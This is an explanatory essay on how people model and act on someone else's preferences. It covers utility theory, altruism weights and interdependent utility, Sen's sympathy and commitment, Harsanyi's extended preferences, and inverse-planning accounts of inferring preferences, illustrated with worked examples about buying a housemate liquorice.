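# Acting on someone else's preferences: how people and other agents model a utility function that is not their own

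## What it means to optimise for another person's preferences

To optimise for another person's preferences is to pick the available option that ranks highest for that person, whatever the chooser's own preferences. People do this all the time, for example when they order for a friend who is late to the restaurant, choose presents, or buy groceries for someone whose tastes they don't share. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how this works, mostly using terms from the theory of rational choice, several of which mean less than they seem to.

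### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to a particular agent (a person, or anything else that chooses), and comparative because it places one item above another. In this sense, "She would rather have liquorice than chocolate" expresses a preference, but "She likes liquorice" does not.

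Preferences rank outcomes, and the description of an outcome has to include everything that matters to the agent. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) says that he has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" when they are described only in those words, because his preference depends on the time of day and what he is eating. The description must also include who eats the food. "I eat liquorice" and "my housemate eats liquorice" are different outcomes, and one person can rank the first low and the second high, which resolves much of the puzzle about why people buy food they dislike.

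Suppose an agent can compare any two outcomes, and her comparisons are transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Hausman pictures her writing a finite set of outcomes on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and ties on the same line. If the lines are then numbered, with higher numbers higher up, the numbering is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Any other numbering that keeps the order would do as well. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, which people pursue and which explains their preferences. Since the early twentieth century, they have mostly started from the preferences and used utility only to mark each outcome's place in the ranking.

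Order alone is not enough when the agent is unsure what her choice will lead to. For that she needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and the standard way to find out is to offer gambles. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Preferences and Utility*, gives the recipe. Take the best and the worst outcome. The utility of anything in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 10, a snack that rates 3 is one she would swap evenly for a 30 per cent chance of her favourite snack and a 70 per cent chance of none. If her preferences obey a few further axioms, the value to her of any gamble is its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by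 their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

People break these axioms in well-documented ways, so the utility numbers are an idealisation of their preferences. The zero and the size of the unit are also arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

To act on a ranking of outcomes, an agent needs a way to work out which actions lead to high-ranking ones. This report uses "planner" to mean whatever finds actions that score well on a given utility function, considered apart from the function itself. The planner works from beliefs, which can be false. Hausman's example is Romeo, who prefers eloping with Juliet to dying but takes the poison because he mistakenly thinks she is dead, not because anything is wrong with his ranking.

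### The housemate's liquorice

A man could walk to the shop to buy his housemate a snack. He isn't hungry himself. If he were, he would rate chocolate 8 and liquorice 1, with 0 for having nothing. He is sure that she rates chocolate 3. About liquorice he is less sure: he gives a probability of 0.8 to her rating it 9, and 0.2 to his having misremembered, in which case she rates it 2. Her expected utility from liquorice, as he sees it, is

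0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

Chocolate would give her 3, so if he goes, he buys liquorice. His own 8 and 1 appear nowhere in the sum.

The probabilities describe his ignorance, since she knows whether she likes liquorice. His model of her utility function is an uncertain estimate of how she ranks outcomes, and here it consists of two candidate functions and a probability for each. Averaging across the two assumes that they share a scale, which is why "nothing" stays at 0 and chocolate at 3 in both. He could be much less than 80 per cent sure and liquorice would still be the better choice. If p is the probability that she likes it, its expected utility, 9p + 2(1 − p), is more than chocolate's 3 whenever p is above one seventh, because she gains six points over chocolate if he is right and loses only one if he is wrong. He could also ring her and ask. Then he would bring liquorice if she likes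 it and chocolate if she doesn't, for an expected 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, which is 0.2 more than if he brought liquorice without asking.

Whether he gets off the sofa also depends on how much weight he gives her satisfaction. Say the walk lowers his own utility by 2 points, and he counts each point of her satisfaction as w points of his. *Taking into account another's preferences*, an online essay on wanting someone else to get what they want, starts from this form, U + aV, where U is one's own utility function, V is the other person's, and a is the weight. Staying at home scores 0. With w = 0.5, the trip scores 0.5 × 7.6 − 2 = 1.8, so he goes. With the same model of her but w = 0.2, it scores 1.52 − 2 = −0.48, so he stays. The break-even weight is about 0.26.

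The same essay describes how two people who each want whatever the other wants can keep deferring to each other and never decide anything. The example avoids this problem because w multiplies her own rating of the snacks, which excludes any weight she may put on his rating.

The sum rests on a larger assumption, that a point on her scale can be compared with a point on his. Nothing in utility theory justifies that comparison. Multiplying all her ratings by ten leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, because the unit is arbitrary. Liquorice then scores 76 and chocolate 30, so he would still buy liquorice. But at w = 0.2 the trip now scores 15.2 − 2 = 13.2, so he would go, whereas before he stayed at home. He needs only her scale to choose the right snack for her, but to decide whether it is worth his walk he also needs an exchange rate between the two scales, which the example simply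 stipulates.

### What she prefers and what is good for her

Suppose a housemate's doctor has told her to give up liquorice for her blood pressure. She understands the advice but would still rather have the liquorice. Someone acting on her preferences brings it to her, while someone acting on her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, brings chocolate or perhaps an apple.

Hausman observes that parents choosing shoes for a seven-year-old think about which pair would be best for the child and give little thought to what they themselves would gain. He uses the example to show that acting on one's preferences need not mean acting in one's own interest. These parents aim at the child's welfare, but the child may well want the other pair, and someone else could set aside their own tastes and aim at what the child wants instead. In delegated choice, as this report uses the term, the aim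 is what the other person would choose.

How much satisfying a person's preferences differs from promoting their welfare depends on what welfare is, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three views: that welfare consists in material conditions such as food and shelter, in the satisfaction of a person's wishes, or in a mental state such as happiness. The second view ties welfare most closely to preferences, but even its defenders usually count only some of them, such as those a person would have if fully informed and thinking clearly. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes the claim that preference satisfaction constitutes welfare from the more modest claim that it is only evidence of welfare. On the evidential view, the housemate's ranking usually deserves trust because she knows what suits her, but it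 can mislead when she doesn't.

Some of a person's preferences aren't about her own life. She may want her money to go to disaster relief, and the gift may satisfy that preference without making her better off. The encyclopedia's entry concludes that preferences can't be closely tied to both welfare and choice, because people base their choices on many concerns besides themselves.

Misinformation differs from bad habits. Suppose the maker has recalled this week's liquorice because it is contaminated, and the man has seen the notice but the woman hasn't. She would ask for liquorice, and he would be right to leave it on the shelf even if he cared only about her preferences, because she never ranked contaminated liquorice above chocolate. In the blood-pressure case she has made no factual mistake, so if he overrides her he replaces her ranking with his own judgement of what is good for her.

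### The parts of the act

The errand depends on four things: the man's own utility function, his model of hers, his reason for acting on that model, and the knowledge and planning that get him to the right shelf. Each can change while the others stay the same. The table starts from the case where w = 0.5 and he goes.

| What changes | How | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| His own tastes | He comes to rate liquorice 9 and chocolate 1 | Goes, and buys her liquorice as before |
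| His model of her | The chance that she rates liquorice 9 drops from 0.8 to 0.1 | Stays: liquorice now scores 2.7 for her and chocolate 3, and neither repays the walk |
| His reason | w drops to 0.2 | Stays |
| His knowledge | He wrongly believes that the shop has run out of liquorice | Stays: chocolate alone gives 0.5 × 3 − 2 = −0.5 |

Three of these changes leave him on the sofa, for three unrelated reasons, and someone watching could not tell which change had occurred. Inferring preferences from behaviour is difficult in general, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) counts this difficulty among the limits of rational choice theory as a description of people.

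People can also differ in how well they act on the same beliefs about someone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common model of imperfect choosers in which the probability of picking an option c is proportional to exp(β × EU(c)), where EU(c) is the option's expected utility. The number β measures how reliably the chooser picks the better option. At zero he picks at random, and as β grows he gets closer to always picking the best option. If the man at the shelf assigns expected utilities of 7.6 to liquorice and 3 to chocolate, he takes the liquorice about 99 times in 100 at β = 1, but only about 61 times in 100 at β = 0.1, even though his beliefs about her preferences are the same.

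The same planner and knowledge can be used to satisfy anyone's preferences. Knowing where the shop is and when it closes would help him just as much if he wanted chocolate for himself. Professional advisers depend on this. A doctor's knowledge of what a treatment does is the same for every patient, but whether to recommend it depends on how this patient trades pain against alertness, or discomfort against a longer life. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (section *Prospect Theory*, under "Whose Values?") tells builders of advisory programs to find out both what is true and what the user values, and to suspect any adviser who never asks about those values.

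The reason for acting can also change while the model stays the same. A hired shopper may care nothing for the woman (w = 0) but still go, because the fee is worth 3 points to him and the walk loses him 2. He needs the same model of her tastes as the housemate does. A flat fee gives him a reason to go to the shop, but no reason to prefer liquorice once he is there. For that, his pay has to depend in some way on her being pleased, through a tip or the hope of being hired again.

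In 1910, the English economist Philip Wicksteed described economic life as machinery by which people work at each other's purposes in order to achieve their own, whatever those may be, in a passage reprinted as Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on how impersonal economic relations help others*. In the extract Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on "non-tuism" in economic relations*, he calls what marks such dealings "non-tuism", from the Latin *tu*, "you". The shopper serves her purposes, but her good is not his motive. He need not be selfish, since he may be saving for a hospital rather than a car. Modelling her preferences doesn't require goodwill either. A housemate with a grudge, and so a negative w, could use the same estimates to find the snack she would most hate.

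### Two disputes

People who accept everything so far still disagree about whose utility function the man is maximising. The sum with w in it gives a single total, which seems clearly to be his, with her ratings as an input.

But that may owe more to the word "preference" than to anything about the man. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes several meanings of the word, including enjoying one thing more than another and judging one thing better when everything relevant is counted. The man prefers chocolate in the enjoyment sense but prefers to buy liquorice when everything is counted. Hausman holds that economists do and should use the all-inclusive sense, in which a woman who stays in because she promised to babysit *prefers* to stay in, however much she would have liked to go out. In that sense, anyone who knowingly buys liquorice is acting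 on his own preferences, and it becomes hard to describe a person who sets them aside. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects this usage and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of this kind. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends it against Angner and other critics.

The rival description is that during the errand the man uses her ranking instead of his own, for some reason other than his own gain. The economist Amartya Sen tries to describe this difference by distinguishing sympathy, where her satisfaction affects his own welfare, from commitment, where he acts for a reason other than his own expected welfare. The purchase alone can't show which description is right, because he buys the liquorice under both.

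The other dispute is about where the 0.8, the 9 and the 2 come from, and how he uses them. He might hold facts about her, gathered from her past choices, as he holds facts about the shop, and calculate from those. Or he might imagine being her at the shelf, with her tastes in place of his, and decide as he normally would. The two procedures can give the same answer, but they should produce different errors. If he imagines himself in her place, he has to keep his own 8 for chocolate from biasing his guess towards chocolate, whereas if he works from stored facts, he is more likely to bring home what she liked last year.

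## Whether acting for someone else serves one's own utility function

The man who buys his housemate liquorice may be doing what he most wants to do. On this view, walking to the shop serves his own utility function because that function includes her satisfaction, along with chocolate and staying on the sofa. The weight w measures how much he values her satisfaction.

### Her satisfaction as one of his wants

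The idea is old in economics. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth wrote that the "first principle" of economics is that self-interest alone moves people, though as Sen (1977) points out in *Rational Fools*, he considered this close enough to the truth in war and trade, not true of people in general. He described the actual person of his century as mostly "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". To work out how two such people would bargain, he had each maximise his own pleasure plus the other's multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy", which is the same as w. In the 1970s Gary Becker built a theory of the family on the same basis, in which parents' utility rises when their children's does.

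This account is attractive because it needs no special theory of helping. The man trades her satisfaction against his comfort as he trades chocolate against money. At w = 0.5 the trip is worth 3.8 to him, so he accepts the 2-point loss of comfort from walking, but if rain raises that loss to 4 he stays in. He also stays in if her sister has just brought her a bag of liquorice and a second would add only a point. People often do help less when helping requires a greater sacrifice or achieves less, and any rival account has to allow for that.

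The calculation becomes harder if she cares about him too. Call him A and her B. Let u_A be what an outcome is worth to him leaving her satisfaction aside, and u_B what it is worth to her leaving his aside. If each also values the other's total satisfaction, with weights a and b, then

U_A = u_A + a·U_B

U_B = u_B + b·U_A

Each total now depends on the other. Substituting her equation into his gives U_A = u_A + a·u_B + ab·U_A, and collecting the U_A terms gives

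U_A = (u_A + a·u_B) / (1 − ab)

By the same steps, U_B = (u_B + b·u_A) / (1 − ab).

With a = b = 0.5, the divisor is 0.75, so U_A is four thirds of u_A plus two thirds of u_B. Suppose A and B are choosing a dinner to share. A rates curry 6 and pizza 3, and B rates curry 0 and pizza 9. U_A is then 8 for curry and 10 for pizza, and U_B is 4 for curry and 14 for pizza. A would choose curry if he were eating alone, but both prefer pizza for the shared dinner.

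Dividing by 1 − ab accounts for feedback between the two. His own enjoyment of the pizza and his pleasure in hers add up to 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5. But she is also pleased that he is pleased, which pleases him, and so on. Each round adds ab times the previous contribution, so his total rises from 7.5 to 9.375 to 9.84 and approaches 10. A commenter under *Taking into account another's preferences* shows that the rounds form a geometric series, which converges only if ab is less than 1.

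As ab approaches 1, the totals grow without limit. At a = b = 0.9 the pizza is worth about 58 to him, and at 0.99 about 598. At exactly 1 his equation becomes 0 = u_A + a·u_B, which is false for almost any dinner, so no pair of totals satisfies both equations. Above 1, each round of the echo is bigger than the one before, so the sum never settles. The formula still gives numbers, but they are meaningless because they no longer describe that sum. With a = b = 2, it gives him −2 for curry and −7 for pizza, which ranks her favourite food lower even though he cares more about her.

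This may be a fault in the notation rather than a fact about devoted couples. Another commenter proposes that each person value the other's own rating instead of the other's total, so that U_A = u_A + a·u_B. Neither total then depends on the other, so the weights can be as large as anyone likes. When ab is below 1, the two versions rank all options identically, because they differ only by the positive factor 1/(1 − ab).

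The echo makes a difference only where b can vary. Suppose the man is choosing between two housemates whom he likes equally and who have the same tastes, but only one of them cares about him. With the echo, a pizza dinner is worth 10 to him with the housemate who cares (b = 0.5) and 7.5 with the other (b = 0). Without the echo, both dinners are worth 7.5. A third commenter prefers the echo because people do seem to get more out of a good thing when someone is glad for them.

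Two people who each want only what the other wants have no u_A or u_B. With a = b = 1, their equations reduce to U_A = U_B, which any shared ranking satisfies. They could both rank curry first or both rank pizza first, so they keep asking each other. The original post connects this deadlock with ab reaching 1, but the absence of u_A and u_B explains it better.

Neither has given a rating of their own, so no choice of weights can produce a decision. Once both do, even very large weights lead to one. With a = b = 2 and no echo, he scores pizza 21 and curry 6, she scores pizza 15 and curry 12, and they order pizza.

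Large weights cause a different problem when tastes conflict. Say he rates one film 6 and another 3, and she rates them the other way round. At a = b = 2, each scores their own favourite 12 and the other's 15, so each insists on seeing the other's favourite.

### Two meanings of "own utility"

The algebra leaves open what U_A measures, so it could be just a number that represents the man's choices. Sen describes how economists who use utility this way make everyone self-interested by definition. They observe someone choosing x when y was available, declare that he has "revealed" a preference for x, and assign x the higher utility. "With this set of definitions you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility", he writes, except by being inconsistent. A single-minded egoist and a "raving altruist" can therefore both count as maximizing their own utility. Sen notes that Joseph Butler argued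 against this way of making everyone selfish in sermons he published in 1726.

On this reading, the claim that the man serves his own utility function rules out only inconsistency. Sen grants that consistency is a real requirement and that observation could in principle refute it, but he thinks it is hard to test outside a laboratory. Someone who buys liquorice on Monday and chocolate on Tuesday may be inconsistent, like variety, or have changed his mind. Sen also objects that a choice can be a compromise among several considerations, with the chooser's welfare only one of them, and that choices are not the only evidence of what someone wants. One can also ask the person, or try to read brain signals during delegated choice.

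Alternatively, U_A could measure how well off the man is. The claim would then be that he helps because he expects to be better off for it, which might be false. Suppose he had to choose between two outcomes. In one, she gets her liquorice, but he always believes that she went without. In the other, she goes without, but he always believes that she enjoyed it. If he wants the pleasure of thinking he pleased her, he should choose the outcome in which he believes she enjoyed it. If he wants her to have the liquorice, he should choose the one in which she gets it. Her satisfaction is in his utility function either way, if "utility function" means only the ranking behind his choices.

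In *Reasons for Altruism*, the philosopher David Schmidtz concludes that a preference is egoistic because of its content, not because of whose preference it is. He makes a similar point about where such preferences come from. A person might take an interest in others because caring only about himself gives him too little to live for. For that to work, he has to come to care about them for their own sake, just as someone who learns to like vegetables for his health ends up liking vegetables. When he later helps a friend, he acts from concern for the friend, even though he first developed that concern for self-regarding reasons.

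### Sympathy and commitment

Sen's own criticism concerns welfare. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) presents it as resting on a distinction between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sen's best-known example, which Schmidtz quotes, is learning that someone is torturing other people. Your response is sympathy if the knowledge makes you sick, and commitment if you feel no worse off yourself but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

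When utility means welfare, the term a·U_B therefore describes sympathy, in which her being better off makes him better off. Sen regards action from sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, since the helper gains by it. Schmidtz disagrees, for the reason just given. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen credits Becker and others with broadening what self-interest contains, but says they still treat rationality as the exclusive pursuit of self-interest.

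In *Rational Fools*, Sen first defines acting from commitment as choosing something that a person believes will leave him worse off than another available option. This excludes anyone who does the right thing and happens to benefit, so Sen widens the definition to include a person who would have chosen the same act even if it had not been the best one for him. Someone who enjoys keeping a promise can then count as committed, provided that he would have kept it even if he hadn't enjoyed it.

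The wider definition depends on what the person would have done in other circumstances, which a record of his purchases doesn't show. Mark Peacock (2019) concludes in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason a person chooses, not in how much welfare he expects from the choice. If so, finding that helpers feel good afterwards does little to show that they helped in order to feel good.

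Schmidtz draws a related distinction between concern and respect. Concern enters a person's preferences, so that other people's welfare becomes one of the things he wants more of. Respect limits what he will do in pursuit of anything he wants. A person can have one without the other. One of Schmidtz's characters would never violate anybody's rights but doesn't care how other people's lives go, while another cares about feeding the poor and would willingly take other people's money to do it. In the notation used here, concern adds a·U_B to the sum, while respect leaves the sum unchanged but removes some options before the person maximises it.

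Respect in this sense is narrower than Sen's commitment, which covers adherence to principles in general. But the formula also extends to promises. A man who has promised to go out may treat staying at home as unavailable, much as he would if it were impossible.

### Acting on a goal that is not one's own

Sen had denied that people aim only at their own welfare, and he later also denied that they always act on their own goals. These claims differ because a person can have a goal, such as saving a forest, that does nothing for his own welfare. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen holds that a person can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond pursuing his own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others.

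He argues for this using situations in which everyone does better if nobody simply pursues their own goals. Suppose the man could clean the kitchen and the woman the bathroom. Each clean room adds 2 to each person's utility, and cleaning it subtracts 3 from the cleaner's. Suppose also that these numbers include everything either of them cares about.

| | She cleans | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| He cleans | 1 each | He gets −1, she gets 2 |
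| He doesn't | He gets 2, she gets −1 | 0 each |

Each player scores one point more by not cleaning, whatever the other does. If both act on their own goals, each ends up with 0, but each gets 1 if both behave as if they ranked cleaning first. In the *Conclusion* to his book on Sen, Peacock remarks that Sen's account of departing from one's own goals closely resembles Sen's account of acting on such an "as-if" ranking. The players do better by their true preferences when they both act on the as-if ranking, even though it differs from those preferences.

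One ordering of outcomes is not enough to describe such a person, so *Rational Fools* proposes "metarankings", or rankings of rankings. The man may prefer leaving the kitchen dirty to cleaning it, and still think it better to be someone who acts on the opposite ranking.

To many philosophers this sounds like a contradiction. If the man goes out for liquorice because she wants it, he is trying to get liquorice, which seems to make that his goal. According to an argument in the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), this holds for individual goals, but some goals are shared and do not reduce to one goal for each participant. That fits the cleaning well, since the two of them pursue a habitable flat together. It fits the liquorice less well, because she wants a snack and that may not be a goal they share.

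Philip Pettit replies that Sen doesn't need the paradox. In *Construing Sen on commitment* (2005), he asks how Sen could reject the belief-desire model of agency, on which people do what they believe will achieve what they want. He thinks Sen pictures such an agent as tied to a fixed, integrated system of standing goals. Someone whose action doesn't serve his standing goals would then seem to be acting on no goal of his own. But people can form new goals, sometimes for a single occasion. Pettit interprets what Sen calls commitment as forming a new goal that puts another person's good first. For a quarter of an hour, the man aims to get her what she would choose, then returns to his ordinary aims.

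In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) agrees with Sen that preference should not be defined by choice and that many different factors influence what people do. But he objects to Sen's remedy of recognizing several notions of preference. He would keep one all-inclusive notion and investigate what determines these preferences. Affection, a promise and a fee can each put "buy liquorice" at the top of the man's ranking, and Hausman thinks the interesting work is explaining how.

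The two replies differ over how much would have to change if Sen's claim were taken literally. Pettit reads the claim as a break with goal-directed choice, so he looks for the mistaken assumption behind it. Hausman thinks the claim leaves the link between preference and choice intact, because a commitment influences the person's preference as it forms, before the choice. Pettit's account is more informative about errands, since it allows for a goal that lasts only as long as the errand.

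### Ranking lives without wishing to help

So far both camps have taken the woman's ratings as given and argued about why the man acts on them. The economist John Harsanyi started instead by asking how anyone can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. His answer relies on preferences about being other people.

Matthew Adler's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014) distinguishes ordinary preferences, which rank outcomes, from extended preferences, which rank pairs (x; i) of an outcome x and a person i who lives through it. To rank (x; Phil) against (y; Jim), a spectator imagines having Phil's circumstances in x and Phil's tastes, then Jim's circumstances in y and Jim's tastes, and asks which he would rather have. In Harsanyi's example, a person can compare eating meat, given his actual tastes, with eating fish, given quite different tastes.

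This could supply the exchange rate the man needed to weigh his walk against her snack. Suppose he thinks going without a snack would be equally bad in either life, and sets both at 0. He sets being her with liquorice at 9. He is then indifferent between being himself with chocolate and a gamble that gives him a two-thirds chance of being her with liquorice and a one-third chance of going without. That puts being himself with chocolate at 6. Since he rated chocolate 8 on his own scale, each of his points is worth three quarters of one of hers, and the 2 points he loses by walking are a loss of 1.5 points on hers.

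An impartial observer who accepted these figures would send him to the shop, because she would gain 7.6 and he would lose 1.5. The man can accept the same figures and still stay on the sofa, because his ranking concerns which life he would rather have, and going to the shop wouldn't give him hers. Harsanyi used extended preferences to model moral judgement, by asking what someone would choose if he had an equal chance of being anybody, but a person can make that judgement without acting on it.

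The game theorist Ken Binmore calls rankings of this kind empathetic preferences and distinguishes them from sympathetic preferences, which include another person's welfare among the things one wants. For example, a confidence trickster needs to know how an offer looks to someone with his victim's hopes and worries, but he can know this without caring about the victim's welfare.

Adler raises two objections to Harsanyi's method. First, there may be facts about the woman that the man could not share and still be himself. If he couldn't have been born to her parents, for example, then it makes no sense to ask how he would like a life that began that way. Second, he might rank lives for reasons unrelated to how well they go. He could prefer being an overworked nurse to being a contented swindler because he disapproves of swindling, and his preference wouldn't show which of them is better off.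 Both objections matter more for comparing whole lives than for comparing snacks, where he has to imagine little more than having different tastes in food.

Harsanyi also assumed that all spectators would arrive at the same extended preferences. Adler drops this assumption and replaces the imagined change of identity with an attitude of care and concern for the people being compared. He calls this attitude sympathy, but unlike Sen's sympathy, it doesn't require the spectator's own welfare to rise and fall with theirs. Some economists also call Harsanyi's comparisons "extended sympathy", although they are describing empathy. Because Adler's comparison involves concern, only Harsanyi's and Binmore's versions separate the ranking of lives entirely from any wish to help.

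### Three people at the same shelf

Three men each buy liquorice for the same woman. The first is a housemate who is fond of her (w = 0.5). The second is a hired shopper who doesn't care about her (w = 0) and gets a flat fee worth 3 points. The third is a former friend who promised on Monday to bring her whatever snack she would like on Friday. They have since quarrelled, so his w is also 0. He resents the errand, and she has forgotten his promise.

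Interdependent utility, in which one person's utility depends on another's, fits the fond housemate best. In Sen's terms, he acts from sympathy if he goes because her pleasure makes him better off. If he would have gone even without that benefit, he also acts from commitment, but the trip alone doesn't show whether he would have.

The hired shopper goes to the shop for the fee, but he can rank being her with liquorice above being her with chocolate as accurately as the housemate can. He is the clearest case of someone with an empathetic preference but no wish to help. If he chose carefully when neither his pay nor his reputation depended on it, he would show some commitment to doing the job properly.

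The promise-keeper is hard to explain with interdependent utility. He puts no value on satisfying her preferences (w = 0), so the trip scores −2 for him and he should stay at home. Yet he goes, and at the shelf he chooses by her ranking. Sen would call this commitment. Pettit would say that he has formed the goal of doing what he promised, and Hausman would say that, because of the promise, he ranks going above staying overall.

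The three men respond differently when circumstances change.

| What changes | Fond housemate | Hired shopper | Promise-keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her expected gain drops from 7.6 to 3.5 | Stays: 0.5 × 3.5 − 2 = −0.25 | Goes | Goes |
| The walk costs 3.5 instead of 2 | Goes: 3.8 − 3.5 = 0.3 | Stays: 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 | Goes, unless he thinks this more than the promise demands |
| She says he needn't bother, but would still like the snack | Goes | Goes only if she still pays | Stays |

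The last row separates affection from promise-keeping most sharply. When she phones to release him from his promise, the promise-keeper loses his reason to buy the liquorice, but she would still gain just as much from it. A bystander trying to infer who is helping whom would learn more from watching that phone call than the purchase.

A defender of interdependent utility can reproduce the whole promise-keeper column by adding a term that makes keeping a promise worth 3 points to him until she releases him. Going then scores 1 and staying 0, as required. But the term was added because he went. It isn't her satisfaction, and nobody has shown that it is his welfare. The two sides now agree about everything he would do and disagree only about whether to call the resulting function his utility. Sen says at the end of *Rational Fools* that his criticisms don't depend on how one defines rationality,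 and that the issue is whether people pursue self-interest in every act.

The defender can make the bolder claim that the promise-keeper goes to avoid feeling guilty, which is a claim about his welfare. If guilt would lower his welfare by 3 and going lowers it by only 2, he goes. Suppose he could instead take a harmless pill that would lower his welfare by 0.5 but permanently remove the guilt. If he only wants to avoid guilt, he takes the pill and stays at home, but if he means to keep his word, he turns it down because the pill doesn't help him keep the promise. No such pill exists, but distractions and excuses can partly relieve guilt, so people should be eager to use them if the guilt account is right.

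A person with one of Pettit's occasional goals should also behave differently from a person with a standing concern. If the fond housemate has a w of 0.5, it should affect his choices whenever he can do something for her. He should give her a lift to the station when she gains 8 from it and he loses 3, and refuse when he loses 5. A person who forms a goal for one errand may go to great trouble over the liquorice and never think of offering a lift. To tell the two apart, one would have to measure what each housemate gains or loses from several favours, and allow for the possibility that affection varies from day to day.

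The cleaning example provides another test if its numbers now stand only for each person's own comfort. When the man cleans the kitchen, it lowers his comfort by 1 point overall and raises hers by 2, whether or not she does the bathroom. If he gives her comfort a fixed weight w, he should clean whenever w is above one half, and her cleaning should make no difference. If he is following a rule that he takes to bind them both, he may clean even with a w of zero, and stop when he finds that she has stopped. A defender of interdependent utility could reply that his fondness for her falls when she shirks. To avoid just adding another term after the fact, the defender would need separate evidence of that fall, such as the man no longer bringing her liquorice.

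## The view that people hold an explicit model of the other's preferences

If a man thinks there is a 0.8 probability that his housemate loves liquorice, one theory holds that he got that number by explaining her behaviour. He has seen her buy liquorice, works out what preferences would lead someone to do that, and remembers the answer. He needn't do any of this consciously. The model is explicit in the sense that he represents her preferences separately from his own.

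### Reward minus cost

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) set out an influential version of this theory in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*. They propose that people, from infancy, assume that others choose whatever gives them the most reward minus cost. Rewards usually come from outcomes, such as having liquorice to eat, and costs from actions, such as walking to get it. With this assumption, the man can predict what she will do from her rewards and costs, or look for rewards and costs that would explain what she did.

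Costs and rewards vary from person to person, since some people find walking harder and some like sweets more. But they also have a common structure: two biscuits are better than one, and a long walk takes more effort than a short one. An observer can account for this common structure and attribute whatever it doesn't explain to the individual.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present the theory as an account of "people's intuitive theory of how people act", not as a claim that people really are utility maximisers. They compare it to intuitive physics, which gets the physical world wrong in general but is accurate enough for catching a ball. So the well-documented ways in which people break the axioms of utility theory don't refute it. The man could buy his own lunch purely out of habit and still explain her lunch as a trade-off between taste and distance. Evidence that people ignore costs when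 they explain someone's choice would count against the theory, whether or not the chooser had ignored them too.

It also follows that people who reason this way will make mistakes when others fall short of the ideal. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that we may be too quick to conclude that someone who failed to help with something easy doesn't care. She may have wanted to help but planned badly, or helping may have been harder for her than it looked.

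### From a purchase to a preference

Cognitive scientists call the backward step inverse planning. Planning starts from a goal and produces an action, and inverse planning starts from an action and produces a guess about the goal. The guess follows Bayes' rule:

P(preferences | action) ∝ P(action | preferences) × P(preferences)

The last term is what the observer believed beforehand. The middle term is the probability that someone with those preferences would have acted that way, and to find it the observer needs some idea of how reliably people pick their better option. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use the rule for imperfect choosers that appeared with the man at the shelf, but with κ in place of 1/β, so that a larger κ means a noisier choice. With two options and κ = 1, she takes liquorice with probability

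1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is how much more liquorice is worth to her than chocolate, after costs.

Suppose the man thinks she prefers either liquorice or chocolate by 1 point, and he initially gives each possibility a probability of 0.50. He then watches her in the shop. Every row of the table starts from 0.50, except the second, which continues from the first.

| What he sees | Chance of this if she prefers liquorice | Chance of this if she prefers chocolate | His belief that she prefers liquorice |
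|---|---|---|---|
| She buys liquorice, and both were equally easy to reach | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| She does the same again | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| She buys liquorice, which was easier to reach by 1 point | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| She buys liquorice, which was harder to reach by 1 point | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| She buys chocolate, although liquorice was easier to reach by 1 point | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

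Two liquorice purchases in a row have a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 if she prefers liquorice and 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.07 if she prefers chocolate. The 0.88 in the table is the first probability divided by their sum. In the third row, liquorice was within easier reach, so even a chocolate lover would have taken it half the time, and he learns less when she takes it. When she goes out of her way for liquorice, he learns more than from an ordinary purchase.

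His own tastes can affect the answer through his starting belief. Suppose that, because he can't stand liquorice, he begins with a probability of only 0.1 that she prefers it. After two purchases at equal distance his probability is 0.45, and after a third it is 0.69. Someone with an explicit model of another person can therefore still project his own preferences onto her, but the error should shrink as he sees more of what she buys. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues leave open how children acquire such starting beliefs. Children may notice that most people like sweets, or they may start by assuming that everyone has the same costs and rewards and learn the exceptions later.

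The example also assumes that he knows how noisy her choices are and which parts of the trip she minds. At κ = 10 she chooses almost at random, and one purchase raises his probability only to 0.52. If she enjoys the walk to the far shelf, a purchase from there reveals less about how much she likes the liquorice. According to the theory, observers assume by default that actions are burdensome and outcomes rewarding, and turn to other explanations when that one fails. How far behaviour can determine all these unknowns at once is a separate mathematical question.

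### What children conclude from a choice

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment that tests whether children infer preferences just by counting choices or also consider how far away each option was. Five-year-olds watched a puppet choose between crackers and cookies twice. It took the crackers when both were equally far away, and the cookies when they were closer. If the children had only counted choices, they should have said that the puppet liked both the same, but they tended to say that it preferred crackers.

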